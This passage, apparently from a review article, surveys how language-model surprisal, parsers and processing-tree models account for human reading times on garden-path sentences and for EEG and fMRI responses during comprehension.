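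When Michaelov and Levy used raw n-gram counts, counts of single words and pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. These correlations don't control for word length or frequency, and a single-word count is itself a measure of frequency, which is known to affect reading. When Shain and colleagues controlled for frequency, GPT-2 predicted reading times better than their n-gram model. The best neural models also did slightly better than the raw counts in Michaelov and Levy's data, so counts of words and pairs probably miss something, even if it is only a better estimate of rare pairs.

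### Looking inside the large models

A large model may still contain more human-like predictions than those it finally gives. A transformer computes in layers, each of which revises the internal activity passed on by the one before. Researchers can take the activity after any layer, apply the model's last step to it, and obtain a provisional probability for the next word. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 models and calculated surprisal at every layer. Here are some of the average gains in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000:

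| Reading data | First fifth of the layers | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee, first-pass time | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia sentences, first-pass time | 34.8 | 9.8 |
| Sentences from novels, self-paced reading | 24.5 | 1.8 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 31.8 |

Early layers predicted the fast measures better, and late layers better predicted the slow, deliberate choices of the Maze task. With each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fit as well as smaller ones or better. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that the field has underestimated large models. But larger models did worse even at their best layer on the Maze times for Natural Stories and in several of the 13 languages they tested separately.

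The surprisals from early layers also resemble those of a two-word n-gram model, and the resemblance fades steadily with depth. So the layers that match readers best have used the least context. This fits Michaelov and Levy's explanation as well as it fits the idea that large models process language as people do. The study also has a statistical problem, because Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results and measured the gains on the data they had used for fitting.

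Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, avoided this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another. They also calculated the depth in the network at which each word's surprisal changes most. Across 81,957 words from eight English corpora and ten models, words whose surprisal settles late took longer to read than equally surprising words whose surprisal settles early. Adding this depth measure improved the prediction of reading times by 0.00026 nats per word. Over 10,000 words, that makes the full set of reading times about 13 times as likely, but it hardly changes the prediction for any one word. The gain also depended on a few corpora. When Riccio and Maturo treated the corpora as a sample of all possible ones, the average net gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

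### Making models forget

Oh and Linzen suggest several ways to make language models more like readers. Developers could train them on 100 million words or fewer, with a large share of child-directed speech, as teams already do in the yearly BabyLM Challenge. Developers could also reward a model for expecting any plausible city after "born in the city of", not only the right one, or remove facts that most readers do not know from a trained model. Some groups have weakened a model's short-term memory by making it favour recent words or by showing it only the last few, and both changes have improved the fit to reading times in some studies. In 2025, however, Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron found that giving transformers a memory that fades like a person's helped them learn language but made their predictions of reading times worse.

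Oh and Linzen also recommend going back to recurrent networks, which must compress everything they have read into a fixed-size summary. So far there is little sign that this would remove the reversal. According to Michaelov and Levy, researchers have not found that a model's architecture affects it. Oh and Linzen therefore also want new experiments, such as timing people as they read a sentence about a real person or place and then asking whether they already knew the fact.

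Each of these remedies limits a network's text, context or goal. A successful remedy would be evidence about which limits human readers have, but it would not make the network's steps easier to follow.

### Do grammars and memory models add anything?

A grammar can help to predict reading times in two ways. It can supply the surprisal, as in the test by Shain and colleagues, where a context-free grammar predicted reading times less well than GPT-2. It can also supply counts of syntactic structure, which the regression uses alongside a neural model's surprisal.

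*Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) takes the second approach, counting the incomplete dependencies and the predicted heads that a reader has to keep in mind. In "the old grey lamb", "the", "old" and "grey" all depend on the same noun. After "grey", the phrase therefore has three incomplete dependencies but only one predicted head, the noun that will complete them. Each count improved the prediction of reading times over a baseline that already included GPT-2 surprisal. The number of predicted heads did somewhat better, though the difference was of borderline significance. Each gain was much smaller than that from some basic properties of the words, but larger than that from GPT-2 surprisal.

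This supports Gibson's claim, which Lewis and Vasishth had rejected, that holding on to a prediction takes effort. It does not mean that memory matters more than predictability in general, because in a regression with many predictors, the estimated effect of each one reflects only what the others leave unexplained, and word frequency already explains much of what surprisal could.

The errors of the large models also suggest a role for memory. On the Natural Stories data, Oh and Schuler found that regressions with surprisal from OPT, one of their three model families, underpredicted reading times at words to which Gibson's theory gives a cost of 3 or more, such as verbs far from their subjects. The error grew with model size. Names and nouns contributed more to the reversal overall, partly because long dependencies are less common in ordinary text.

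### What a gain in fit can hide

A model can help predict reading without having learned anything about sentence structure. In *Structure in Training Data Matters Less Than Expected*, Škrjanec trained three models with GPT-2 small's design on 13 million tokens. The first learned from normal English, the second from text with each adjacent pair of words swapped, and the third from sentences with their words in random order. The third model could learn little more than which words tend to occur together, and it predicted normal English very badly. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain, was 3,161, compared with 104 for the model trained on normal text.

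Surprisal from the model trained on randomly ordered sentences improved the fit to reading times on all four corpora that Škrjanec tested. The model trained on normal English improved it most, so word order and structure do contribute something. But an improved fit alone does not show that the model, or the reader, has analysed the sentences.

The reading times can also be wrong. Many studies rely on the Natural Stories texts, which contain more rare constructions than ordinary prose because their editors wanted to test theories of sentence structure. On 12 May 2025, the maintainers of languageMIT's *Natural Stories Corpus* repository on GitHub announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned by one position, so each time was matched to a neighbouring word. They corrected the files and advised researchers to rerun their analyses. The Maze data were not affected.

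The error affects several results described above, although most of them have support from other data. Oh and Schuler found the same reversal in the Dundee eye-tracking data, and five of the six datasets Shain and colleagues used did not contain the error. In the sixth, the self-paced reading of Natural Stories, Shain and colleagues had noticed two oddities. Very surprising words seemed to take longer to read than their surprisal implied, and more probable words took longer to read when surprisal was held constant. The misalignment may have caused one or both, but only a new analysis could confirm that.

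The largest limitation is that writers of stories and news try to be understood, and their texts seldom contain the structures known to cause readers difficulty, as Michaelov and Levy note. A model can therefore rank first on ordinary text with little more than word frequencies and word pairs. Such a model can fail badly on other text. In the experiment by Nusbaumer and colleagues, when four or nine words separated a verb from its subject, surprisal from n-gram models did not help predict reading time on the verb beyond the verb's length and frequency.

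Ordinary sentences are still useful for testing surprisal theory on hard ones. Timkey and colleagues estimate the reading delay per bit of surprisal from an experiment's ordinary filler sentences, much as Nusbaumer and colleagues did from stories, and then test whether the same rate predicts the delay in garden-path sentences.

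## Which models explain sentences that mislead readers?

Surprisal theory explains the delay at "remained" in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" in the same way as the delay at any other unexpected word. If the theory is right, each bit of surprisal should slow readers as much in an experiment's garden-path sentences as in its ordinary filler sentences. Small experiments found that language models predict too short a delay in garden-path sentences, but these experiments had too few readers to show how the gap varies between constructions or sentences.

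### The size of the slowdown

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, timed 2,000 people in online self-paced reading. Each person read 92 sentences, of which 40 were fillers from published texts. The rest came from several constructions, with only four sentences of each kind per person, because readers get used to a garden path that they meet repeatedly. Three of the constructions lead into the same words:

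| Garden-path sentence | What the control adds | Slowdown at the word after "remained" |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

Each figure is an average over 24 sets of sentences. In the fillers, each bit of GPT-2 surprisal added about 1.1 ms to the reading time of a word and the same amount to that of the next word. At these rates, GPT-2 and a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia both predict a slowdown of 7 ms for the "fed" sentences, about one-thirtieth of the actual slowdown.

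Timkey, Dillon and Linzen give a simplified version of the calculation for "remained" and the two words after it. GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the garden path than in the control, which predicts a slowdown of 8 ms at 2 ms per bit. Readers slowed down by more than 300 ms. At that rate, a 300 ms slowdown would require a difference of 150 bits, which would make "remained" about 10⁴⁵ times less likely in the garden path.

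A few very long reading times can raise an average, so Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of the long ones. The estimated slowdowns fell by about half but were still 3 to 27 times as large as predicted, depending on the construction.

The language models also failed to predict how the slowdown differed between constructions. Readers slowed down three times as much in the "fed" sentences as in the "found" sentences, but the models' predictions for the three constructions were too close to tell apart. The slowdown also varied within constructions, ranging from 59 to 258 ms among the "attacked" sentences. Surprisal accounted for slightly over half of the explainable differences between sentences in the "found" construction and for less in the others.

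Some experimental sentences contained grammatical errors, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". No parse allows "stops" here, yet the error slowed readers by only 57 ms. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may blame a typo or their own memory and carry on, whereas a garden-path sentence has a correct parse that they need to look for. Many didn't find that parse, and after garden paths like the one about the girl and the lamb, people answered only 44 per cent of questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly, compared with 78 per cent after the controls.

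### Moving on and going back

Readers can't look back in self-paced reading, so the method can't show what they do with the additional 200 ms. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people who read the same experimental sentences. They calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using transformers of many sizes, recurrent networks, Mamba models, RNNGs and two models that randomly forget parts of the context. They then distinguished between times when readers' eyes moved forward from a word and times when they moved back.

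The table shows how much the garden-path sentences differed from their controls, averaged over the three constructions. The critical word is the one that rules out the first parse, such as "remained".

| Difference from the control | Readers | Closest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the critical word, if the eyes then move on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Time on the next word, if the eyes then move on | 16 ms | 12 ms |
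| How often the eyes go back from the critical word | +92% | +8% |
| How often the eyes go back from the next word | +102% | +21% |
| Time until the eyes pass the critical word, if they first go back | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Time until the eyes pass the next word, if they first go back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The times in the last two rows cover only the occasions on which readers went back, and include all the rereading they did before moving past the word. So garden paths seem to slow many readings a little and some a lot. Surprisal accounts only for the small slowdowns, and sometimes underestimates even those. In sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, readers who moved on from the word after "remained" had slowed down by 33 ms, while GPT-2 predicted 11 ms.

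Garden-path sentences can slow readers more than other sentences with equally surprising words. Timkey, Huang and colleagues compared critical words in garden-path sentences with filler words at about the same position in the sentence, all with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits. When readers' eyes went back from the following word, they took an average of 802 ms to get past that word in the fillers and 1,840 ms in the garden paths. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap. The delay per bit may grow at high surprisal, which would make a rate estimated from ordinary sentences too low for garden paths, but this can't fully explain the difference. Any curve that converts surprisal to reading time gives equally surprising words the same time, so it must be too high for the fillers or too low for the garden paths.

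Surprisal also falls far short by another calculation. The highest plausible rate for any of the models was 12.4 ms per bit, for an RNNG. At that rate, the garden path would need 34 more bits than the control to produce an effect of about 420 ms, the low end of the estimate for the 584 ms effect, but the model gave no word in the experimental sentences more than 25 bits. Larger models trained on more text predicted smaller garden-path effects, and the models that forget part of the context did no better.

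The success with forward reading needs some caution because the researchers sorted the readings by what the eyes did next. The cases where readers moved on may include many in which they had the right parse from the start or did not notice a problem. The estimates are also uncertain. The 17 ms could plausibly be anything from 6 to 27 ms, a range that includes the predicted 12 ms but also quite different predictions.

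*What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a summary from the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the work, discusses developers who use one AI system to simulate how a person would respond to another system's instructions. If the simulated person isn't confused where real people are, the developers won't notice that an instruction is ambiguous.

### Limiting the number of parses

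Language models may be less surprised than people because they keep more interpretations available, in which case surprisal theory could still be right. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this by limiting the number of parses that RNNGs keep, known as the beam width. They trained 20 RNNGs, half with a top-down strategy and half with a left-corner one, and ran each with 12 beam widths from 1 to 1,000. A narrow beam should lose the parse in which the girl receives the lamb, leaving only parses that do not allow "remained".

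The predicted garden-path effects were largest at beam widths of about 2 to 10 and shrank at wider beams. They were smallest at a width of 1, where the network kept only one parse. That parse was often so poor that "remained" was almost as surprising in the control sentence as in the garden-path sentence.

The researchers also forced the network to follow the wrong parse. They kept 1,000 parses, removed those in which "fed" is a participle, and calculated surprisal from the rest. In another condition they made sure the right parse was always available, because even a beam of 1,000 often lacked it. The forced version predicted a larger slowdown, as the hypothesis requires, but both versions underestimated the human one by orders of magnitude.

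The small grammar for the girl and the lamb shows why this might happen. A parser that kept only its main-verb parse would assign "remained" infinite surprisal, which predicts that the reader never gets past the word. If the word instead has the small probability assumed earlier for an RNNG in the same position, its surprisal is 13.3 bits, 9 more than in the control. At 2 ms per bit, that predicts a delay of 18 ms, which the reader would barely notice. Explicit parses alone therefore do not fix the surprisal account, because neither version describes what a reader does after the parse fails.

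The beam width causes another problem. If people can keep only a fixed number of parses in mind, the width that fits ordinary sentences best should also predict the largest garden-path effects. But surprisal fitted the ordinary filler sentences better as the beam grew wider, with little gain beyond a width of about 25.

### Training GPT-2 on the slowdowns

Yoshida and colleagues tried to build a network whose surprisals were large enough, rather than test ready-made ones, by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. The training program predicts the reading time for each word from its surprisal and that of the two words before it, then adjusts GPT-2's weights to bring the prediction closer to the human time. It estimates the delay per bit of surprisal from words outside the critical region and penalises changes to this rate. Without the penalty, training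 lowered surprisal elsewhere in the sentence, which raised the delay per bit and so inflated the predictions for the critical words.

In each round, the researchers held out one sentence pair of each type and made sure that its ambiguous verbs and critical words did not appear in the training sentences. The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 small, the best of the three sizes, captured on the held-out sentences at the word after "remained":

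| Construction | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained… | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained… | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained… | 15% | 73% |

The fine-tuned network also ranked the three constructions in the same order as readers, and its surprisals fitted reading times for three collections of ordinary text better than they had before fine-tuning. Some of what it learned carried over to new constructions. Training on "fed" sentences alone raised the predicted slowdown for "found" sentences from 10 to 52 ms, and for "attacked" sentences from 18 to 49 ms. However, the network became worse at predicting text, with perplexity on the Natural Stories texts rising from 53 to 80. Its accuracy on a test of English grammar fell only from 82 to 80 per cent.

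Yoshida and colleagues then tried the method on the slowdown at the verb of object relative clauses, which most researchers attribute to memory. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 predicted a speed-up. Afterwards, the best network captured only 22 per cent of the slowdown, and fine-tuning mostly worsened the fit to ordinary reading. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether larger or more varied training data would help.

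### Can any result refute surprisal theory?

The fine-tuned network removes one argument against surprisal theory, that no language model could succeed because all of them had failed so far. But it leaves the eye-tracking result unexplained. Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested it on self-paced reading times, which combine the first look at a word with any repair that follows. The same surprisals would also have to fit a delay of about 17 ms when the eyes move on and a delay of several hundred milliseconds when they go back. If fine-tuning makes "remained" surprising enough to add well over 100 ms to a key press, the predicted forward reading time should also rise, probably far above 17 ms. Testing the fine-tuned network on the eye-tracking data would settle this.

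Comparing words matched for surprisal shows that no curve relating surprisal to reading time can make the existing models' surprisals fit the data. It doesn't rule out every version of surprisal theory, because a fine-tuned network would assign the critical word a higher surprisal, and the filler words would no longer match it.

The two proposals by Yoshida and colleagues would limit researchers' freedom to train another network after each failure. The first is to restrict where the probabilities come from. It takes literally Hale's principle that the frequency of what people have read and heard affects how they process it. Researchers would have to decide whether a network may learn from anything except ordinary text, and whether it may see more text than a person does. A strict version would exclude the fine-tuned GPT-2, which learned from the kind of reading times it has to predict. It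 would allow networks like the RNNGs in the beam-width experiment, which learned from 100 million words chosen to resemble what a person hears and reads before adulthood. The surprisals from those RNNGs are far too small, which is already evidence against the restricted theory, though another network trained on similar text might do better.

The other proposal is to claim that readers really hold the competing parses in mind, and to look for those parses in the brain. Readers would need to hold only the parses that seriously compete, such as the two readings of "fed", rather than every possible parse. The claim would make surprisal theory incompatible with reanalysis, because a reader who already has the right parse doesn't need to build it. Without the claim, both could be true at different levels of explanation.

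The eye-tracking results point to a more modest theory. Timkey, Huang and colleagues suggest that surprisal may measure the effort of recognising a word, and perhaps also of successfully fitting it into the sentence, but not the extra effort when the fit fails. Eye movements could contradict this theory, since it must also predict forward reading times correctly in garden paths. The 33 ms delay for which GPT-2 predicted 11 ms would be the first case to examine.

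### Repairing the first parse

In two-stage theories, readers first build one parse or a few, then begin a separate process of reanalysis if a word fits none of them. According to Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, a complete theory of this kind has to specify the difficulty of ordinary parsing, a way of detecting failure and the difficulty of reanalysis. An RNNG with a narrow beam might supply the first two, with surprisal as the measure of ordinary difficulty and a sudden jump in surprisal as the sign of failure, but it provides no measure of the difficulty of reanalysis.

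Researchers disagree about how readers repair a misreading. Some think readers simply process the words again. Others think readers edit the sentence structure they have already built, as Lewis's NL-Soar does when it cuts a link and attaches a phrase elsewhere. Huang and colleagues list several factors that may make this editing harder, including how much of the old structure readers must discard and how much the roles in the described event change.

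We can apply this account to their three constructions. In the "found" sentence, the lamb changes from the object of "found" to the subject of a new clause, but the girl still finds something. In the "attacked" sentence, the lamb leaves the first clause, so "attacked" no longer has an object. In the "fed" sentence, the main verb becomes part of the subject, and the girl changes from giving food to receiving it. The slowdowns increase in the same order, from 64 to 150 to 202 ms. The account explains a ranking that the language models missed, but only after the fact, and it does not predict how long the slowdowns last.

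Another result from the same experiment fits a two-stage theory. In "Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything", the verb "decides" shows that the relative clause describes the executive, the more distant noun. This slowed readers by 27 ms compared with a version in which the clause could describe either noun. There was no clear slowdown when the clause had to describe the nearer noun. Readers seem to attach the clause to the nearest noun and revise the parse only if that is wrong. If they kept all parses, the version with two possible nouns should have been easier than both others, because both parses add to the probability of the verb. Earlier experiments sometimes found that pattern, and the demands of the comprehension questions may determine which of the two patterns appears.

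*Retracing the garden-path* (2024) tested whether readers go back to the parts of a sentence that they need to rebuild its structure, and found no support for this. It concluded that people reread garden-path sentences more often to confirm an interpretation than to revise one, so rereading is weaker evidence for repair than it seems. The additional 584 ms in the eye-tracking experiment may therefore include a good deal of checking. Timkey, Huang and colleagues also mention other possible causes of failure, such as a conflict between two interpretations or a problem retrieving the right noun from memory.

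### A tree of hidden events

Most of these comparisons use average reading times, which may not describe any single reading. For example, if a repair takes 470 ms but only a third of readings need one, the average slowdown is about 157 ms. Paape and Vasishth (2022), in *Estimating the True Cost of Garden Pathing*, therefore modelled each reading as a series of hidden events, in which the reader may or may not pay attention, take the wrong parse, and try to repair it. Their model also allowed for "triage", in which a reader quickly rejects a sentence without attempting a repair, but a later comparison showed that triage did not improve the fit.

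*Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) extended the model to six experiments that used eye tracking, ordinary self-paced reading, self-paced reading with a key for going back, and the Maze task. The model is a multinomial processing tree, a diagram of branching events with a probability at each branch. It predicts reading times, rereading and people's answers together.

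When readers don't reread a garden-path sentence, the tree contains four ways for them to answer yes to a question such as "Did the girl attack the lamb?" Using rounded values from the middle of the fitted ranges, we can assume that they pay attention 91 per cent of the time, take the wrong parse in 67 per cent of garden-path sentences, and succeed in 42 per cent of the repairs they attempt without looking back. Even with the right parse, they answer yes 30 per cent of the time, because they can reasonably infer that the girl attacked the lamb.

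| What happened | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The reader wasn't paying attention and guessed yes | 0.09 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The reader had the right parse but inferred yes | 0.91 × 0.33 × 0.30 | 0.09 |
| The reader had the wrong parse and the repair failed | 0.91 × 0.67 × 0.58 | 0.35 |
| The repair succeeded but the reader inferred yes | 0.91 × 0.67 × 0.42 × 0.30 | 0.08 |

The total is 0.57, while people in the experiment by Huang and colleagues answered yes to 63 per cent of such questions after sentences of this type. The tree can attribute wrong answers to different causes, which a surprisal value cannot do.

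The model also separates two delays. Taking the wrong parse adds 11 to 18 ms at the critical word, even without a repair. A repair without rereading adds 441 to 494 ms, and readers postpone it to the next word in 65 to 70 per cent of cases. The smaller delay is close to the 17 ms that Timkey, Huang and colleagues measured when readers' eyes moved on, although the two studies used different readers and different analyses.

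These estimates can be combined to give the average slowdown. About 90 per cent of readers pay attention, and garden-path sentences make the wrong parse about 50 percentage points more likely than the controls do. Multiplying these figures by the 70 per cent who postpone the repair and by a delay of 470 ms gives an average slowdown of about 150 ms at the next word. This matches the 150 ms in the "attacked" sentences, which is expected because the estimates were partly based on those reading times.

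Paape and colleagues tested how well the tree and a statistical model based on GPT-2 surprisal predicted held-out observations. Compared with a baseline that used only word length, the surprisal model improved prediction by 2,191 nats and the tree by 9,114. Adding surprisal to the tree raised the gain to 9,453, so predictability contributes something that the hidden events leave out. The tree's advantage was greatest for long reading times and for trials with rereading.

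The tree has two advantages in the comparison that don't depend on reanalysis. It combines several distributions of reading times, which probably helps it describe occasional long pauses whatever their cause, while the surprisal model has only one. Users also specify which sentences are ambiguous for the tree, while GPT-2 receives only the words. But the tree predicts too many correct interpretations after rereading and too few wrong ones without rereading. For the Maze data, it predicted slightly more misinterpretations of the control sentences than of the garden paths, perhaps because of the incorrect assumption that readers postpone repairs as often in the Maze task as in self-paced reading.

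### Predicted or only fitted?

Every event in the tree has a name, and a researcher can change its probability and calculate the effects. But the tree contains no grammar, so it can't parse "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", identify the two uses of "fed", or determine what a repair would involve. The 441 to 494 ms range only describes how long repairs took in these experiments, and the model doesn't explain why they should take about half a second.

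The figure may not carry over to other settings. Paape and Vasishth (2025), in *Context ameliorates but does not eliminate garden-pathing*, fitted a similar tree to data from 319 readers and found that a sentence's context changed both the chance of taking the wrong parse and how difficult the repair was.

It seems easier to predict how often readers will be misled. *A Comparative Analysis of Predictors for Local Ambiguity Resolution* (2026) compared several predictors on 11 types of sentence. The most reliable one, based on how people complete the beginning of a sentence, predicted both reading times and the accuracy of answers. If most people continue "The girl fed the lamb" as though the girl were doing the feeding, most will probably read it that way too. Researchers could collect such completions for a new sentence before timing any readers, and a language model might be able to supply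 them instead of volunteers. *Modeling latent processes during garden-pathing with data from a large benchmark study*, by Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, applied the tree to data from the 2,000 readers and let surprisal influence the probability of taking the wrong parse.

It is harder to predict how much the repair slows readers. The memory-based parser of Lewis and Vasishth comes closest to an advance prediction. For "The assistant forgot the student was standing", which has the same ambiguity as the "found" sentences, it produced a slowdown of 65 ms, compared with 61 ms in the experiment they modelled. Nineteen years later, Huang and colleagues measured 64 ms for the "found" sentences, with different words and far more readers. The agreement is encouraging, but Lewis and Vasishth had set their one adjustable number with the earlier experiment in view, and this is the mildest of the three garden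 paths.

The harder sentences would be a better test. At the 2005 parser's 50 ms per rule, a repair of about 470 ms would take nine rules, or fewer if it included some retrievals. A modeller could write out the steps that reinterpret the girl as the person being fed rather than the person feeding, keep the adjustable parameter at its 2005 value of 140 ms, and calculate the delay before looking at any reading times. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the two eye-tracking and beam-width studies ran the 2005 parser on the benchmark sentences, but the reading times are public, so the prediction could be tested and might turn out to be wrong.

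## Which models match brain activity during comprehension?

A delay in reading could come from recognising a word, retrieving an earlier one or repairing a parse. Brain recordings could help to tell these apart because they show when and where activity changes. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp to the millisecond, but locates their source only roughly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood to within a few millimetres, but blood flow lags several seconds behind brain activity. Electrodes on the surface of the brain give good timing and location, but are used only in patients who need them for medical reasons, such as epilepsy. The areas that respond most to language, known as the language network, lie mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*,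 brain areas that respond to difficult tasks of all kinds show little or no sensitivity to complex syntax.

Researchers compare models with these recordings in two ways. They can calculate a single named quantity for each word, such as surprisal or the number of steps a parser takes, and look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. Or they can take all of a neural network's internal values for a word, often more than a thousand, and fit a formula that predicts brain activity from them.

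### From parser steps to a brain signal

If building a phrase takes effort, activity should be higher at words where the parser builds more phrases. For "The girl fed the lamb", the three parsing strategies give different counts:

| Strategy | The | girl | fed | the | lamb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left-corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom-up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

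Researchers add such counts to a regression that already includes word frequency and the loudness of the speech, and test whether the counts improve the prediction of the signal. For EEG, they can fit the regression separately at each moment after a word begins. For fMRI, they first spread each count over several seconds to imitate the slow blood response, which blurs the differences between neighbouring words. In *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models*, Stanojević, Brennan and colleagues (2022) found that their top-down and left-corner counts correlated at more than 0.95 after this step, so they had to leave one out.

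*Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* lists the assumptions behind comparing a comprehension model with brain activity: a grammar, a procedure for applying it word by word, a way of choosing between parses, a measure of effort, and a function that converts effort into a brain signal. An error in any of them could cause a poor fit.

### An early and a late response to structure

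Hale, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search*, recorded EEG from 33 people as they listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They trained an RNNG, a network that builds explicit parses, on the other eleven chapters, about 25,000 words, and then ran it on the first chapter with six beam widths.

When the program explored more parser actions before reaching a word, the voltage tended to be more positive about 600 ms after the word began. This resembles the P600, a response to ungrammatical sentences in earlier experiments. Higher surprisal from the RNNG predicted a more positive voltage at the front of the head after about 250 ms. Surprisal from a recurrent network without explicit phrases, trained on the same chapters, did not reliably predict the voltage.

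Hale and colleagues also removed one part of the RNNG. When the full network completes a phrase such as "the girl", it compresses the phrase into a single list of numbers, while the reduced network keeps the separate words and brackets. The reduced network still predicted the late response, and the full network was not clearly better, but only the full network reliably predicted the early one. The researchers could link compression to the early response only because they knew what each part of the model does.

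The effects are small, however. The best result for the early response corresponds to a gain of about 6.6 nats over tens of thousands of recordings of single words. Eight of the 24 combinations of four measures and six beam widths gave significant effects, none of them at the two widest beams. The comparison also favoured the RNNG, because it learned from parsed sentences while the ordinary network had to learn syntax from a text shorter than most novels.

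Brennan and Hale (2019), in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, used the same recordings to test three simpler models, which predicted only the next word's part of speech. A context-free grammar predicted the text worst, with a perplexity of 12.9, compared with 9.5 for a recurrent network and 7.7 for a model that used only the previous two parts of speech. Yet the grammar's surprisal improved the prediction of EEG signals between about 200 and 500 ms, even when both other models were included. This held only for content words such as nouns and verbs. The other two models also accounted for responses that the grammar did not, some of them starting at about 100 ms.

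Higher surprisal went with a more negative voltage in Brennan and Hale's analysis but a more positive one in the RNNG study, in both cases at the front of the head and at roughly the same time. Brennan and Hale suggest that the brain may respond differently to an unexpected word and to an unexpected part of speech. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing in a new experiment. In an earlier EEG study that used isolated sentences, Stefan Frank and colleagues found no effect of grammar-based predictions beyond that of predictions based on word sequences.

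### Which regions follow the parser

*Syntactic structure building in the anterior temporal lobe during natural story listening* found that the amount of structure at each word of *Alice* predicted fMRI activity in the left anterior temporal lobe. It found no evidence of an effect in inferior frontal areas, although neuroscientists have long linked syntax to the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. Hale, Lutz and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling fMRI time courses with linguistic structure at various grain sizes*, also found that richer grammars improved the fit in the anterior temporal lobe, while only n-gram models helped in the inferior frontal gyrus. Brennan, Stabler and colleagues (2016), in *Abstract linguistic structure correlates with temporal activity during naturalistic comprehension*, scanned 25 listeners and found effects of grammar in the left anterior and posterior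 temporal lobe. Models of word sequences predicted activity there too, and in a wider network.

Studies using RNNGs have partly restored the evidence for a frontal role in comprehension. Brennan, Dyer and colleagues (2020), in *Localizing syntactic predictions using recurrent neural network grammars*, reported that an RNNG's surprisal explained activity in the left posterior temporal lobe beyond what a strong recurrent network's surprisal explained. The number of parser steps predicted activity in the left temporal lobe and the inferior frontal gyrus. *Localizing Syntactic Composition with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* also reports improvements in frontal and temporal regions. Effects in the left temporal lobe are the most consistent result across these studies.

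The order in which people build phrases is less clear. Stanojević and colleagues found that top-down counts from a context-free grammar fit fMRI better than bottom-up counts. Top-down counts were also the strongest syntactic predictor for the Dutch stories in *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*. But when Matthew Nelson and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the skull, bottom-up and left-corner counts fit better than top-down ones.

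### Structure beyond predictability

Levy's "causal bottleneck" implies that counts of parser steps should not improve a regression that already includes the right surprisal. Stanojević and colleagues tested this with fMRI recordings of 20 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Their regression included surprisal from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They fit the regression on about 13 minutes of each recording and tested it on another 13.

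Stanojević and colleagues compared step counts from a context-free grammar with counts from combinatory categorial grammar, in which "the girl fed" is already a phrase. To measure what each grammar contributed, they shifted its counts by half the recording, so that the counts no longer lined up with the words, and recorded how much the prediction error grew. Summed over 360 brain regions, the error grew by 0.489 for the categorial grammar and 0.36 for the context-free one. Both grammars added something beyond surprisal. The researchers had scaled the signals to a standard deviation of 1, so the larger increase averages only 0.0014 standard deviations per region.

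The categorial parser's steps mattered more than surprisal in parts of the left temporal lobe and where it meets the parietal lobe, while surprisal mattered more in the superior temporal gyri, which run along the upper edge of the temporal lobe on both sides of the brain.

Stanojević and colleagues also tested a single parsing operation. In "The girl fed the lamb quietly", an eager parser has already built a complete sentence by "lamb", but "quietly" has to modify "fed the lamb". Their "reveal" operation rearranges the structure to expose that phrase, so the parser doesn't have to start again. This is consistent with how little readers notice such additions. Counts from the parser with this operation fit activity in the left posterior temporal lobe and some frontal areas better than counts from the parser without it, and no region showed the opposite pattern.

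The study counted the steps in only one parse of each sentence, so it doesn't explain garden-path effects in reading. It also estimated surprisal with a very large language model, which Oh and Schuler advise against in studies of reading. If their advice also holds for brain activity, a poor estimate of predictability could account for part of the structural effect. Repeating the analysis with GPT-2 would test this.

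### Predicting activity from a network's internal values

In the mapping method, researchers take a network's internal values for each word from one layer, rather than choosing a quantity in advance. They fit a weight for each value on part of the brain recording and use the weights to predict the rest. According to Stanojević and colleagues, Martin Schrimpf's group found in 2021 that the better a network predicted the next word, the better its internal values predicted brain activity. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found that the middle layers matched brain activity best.

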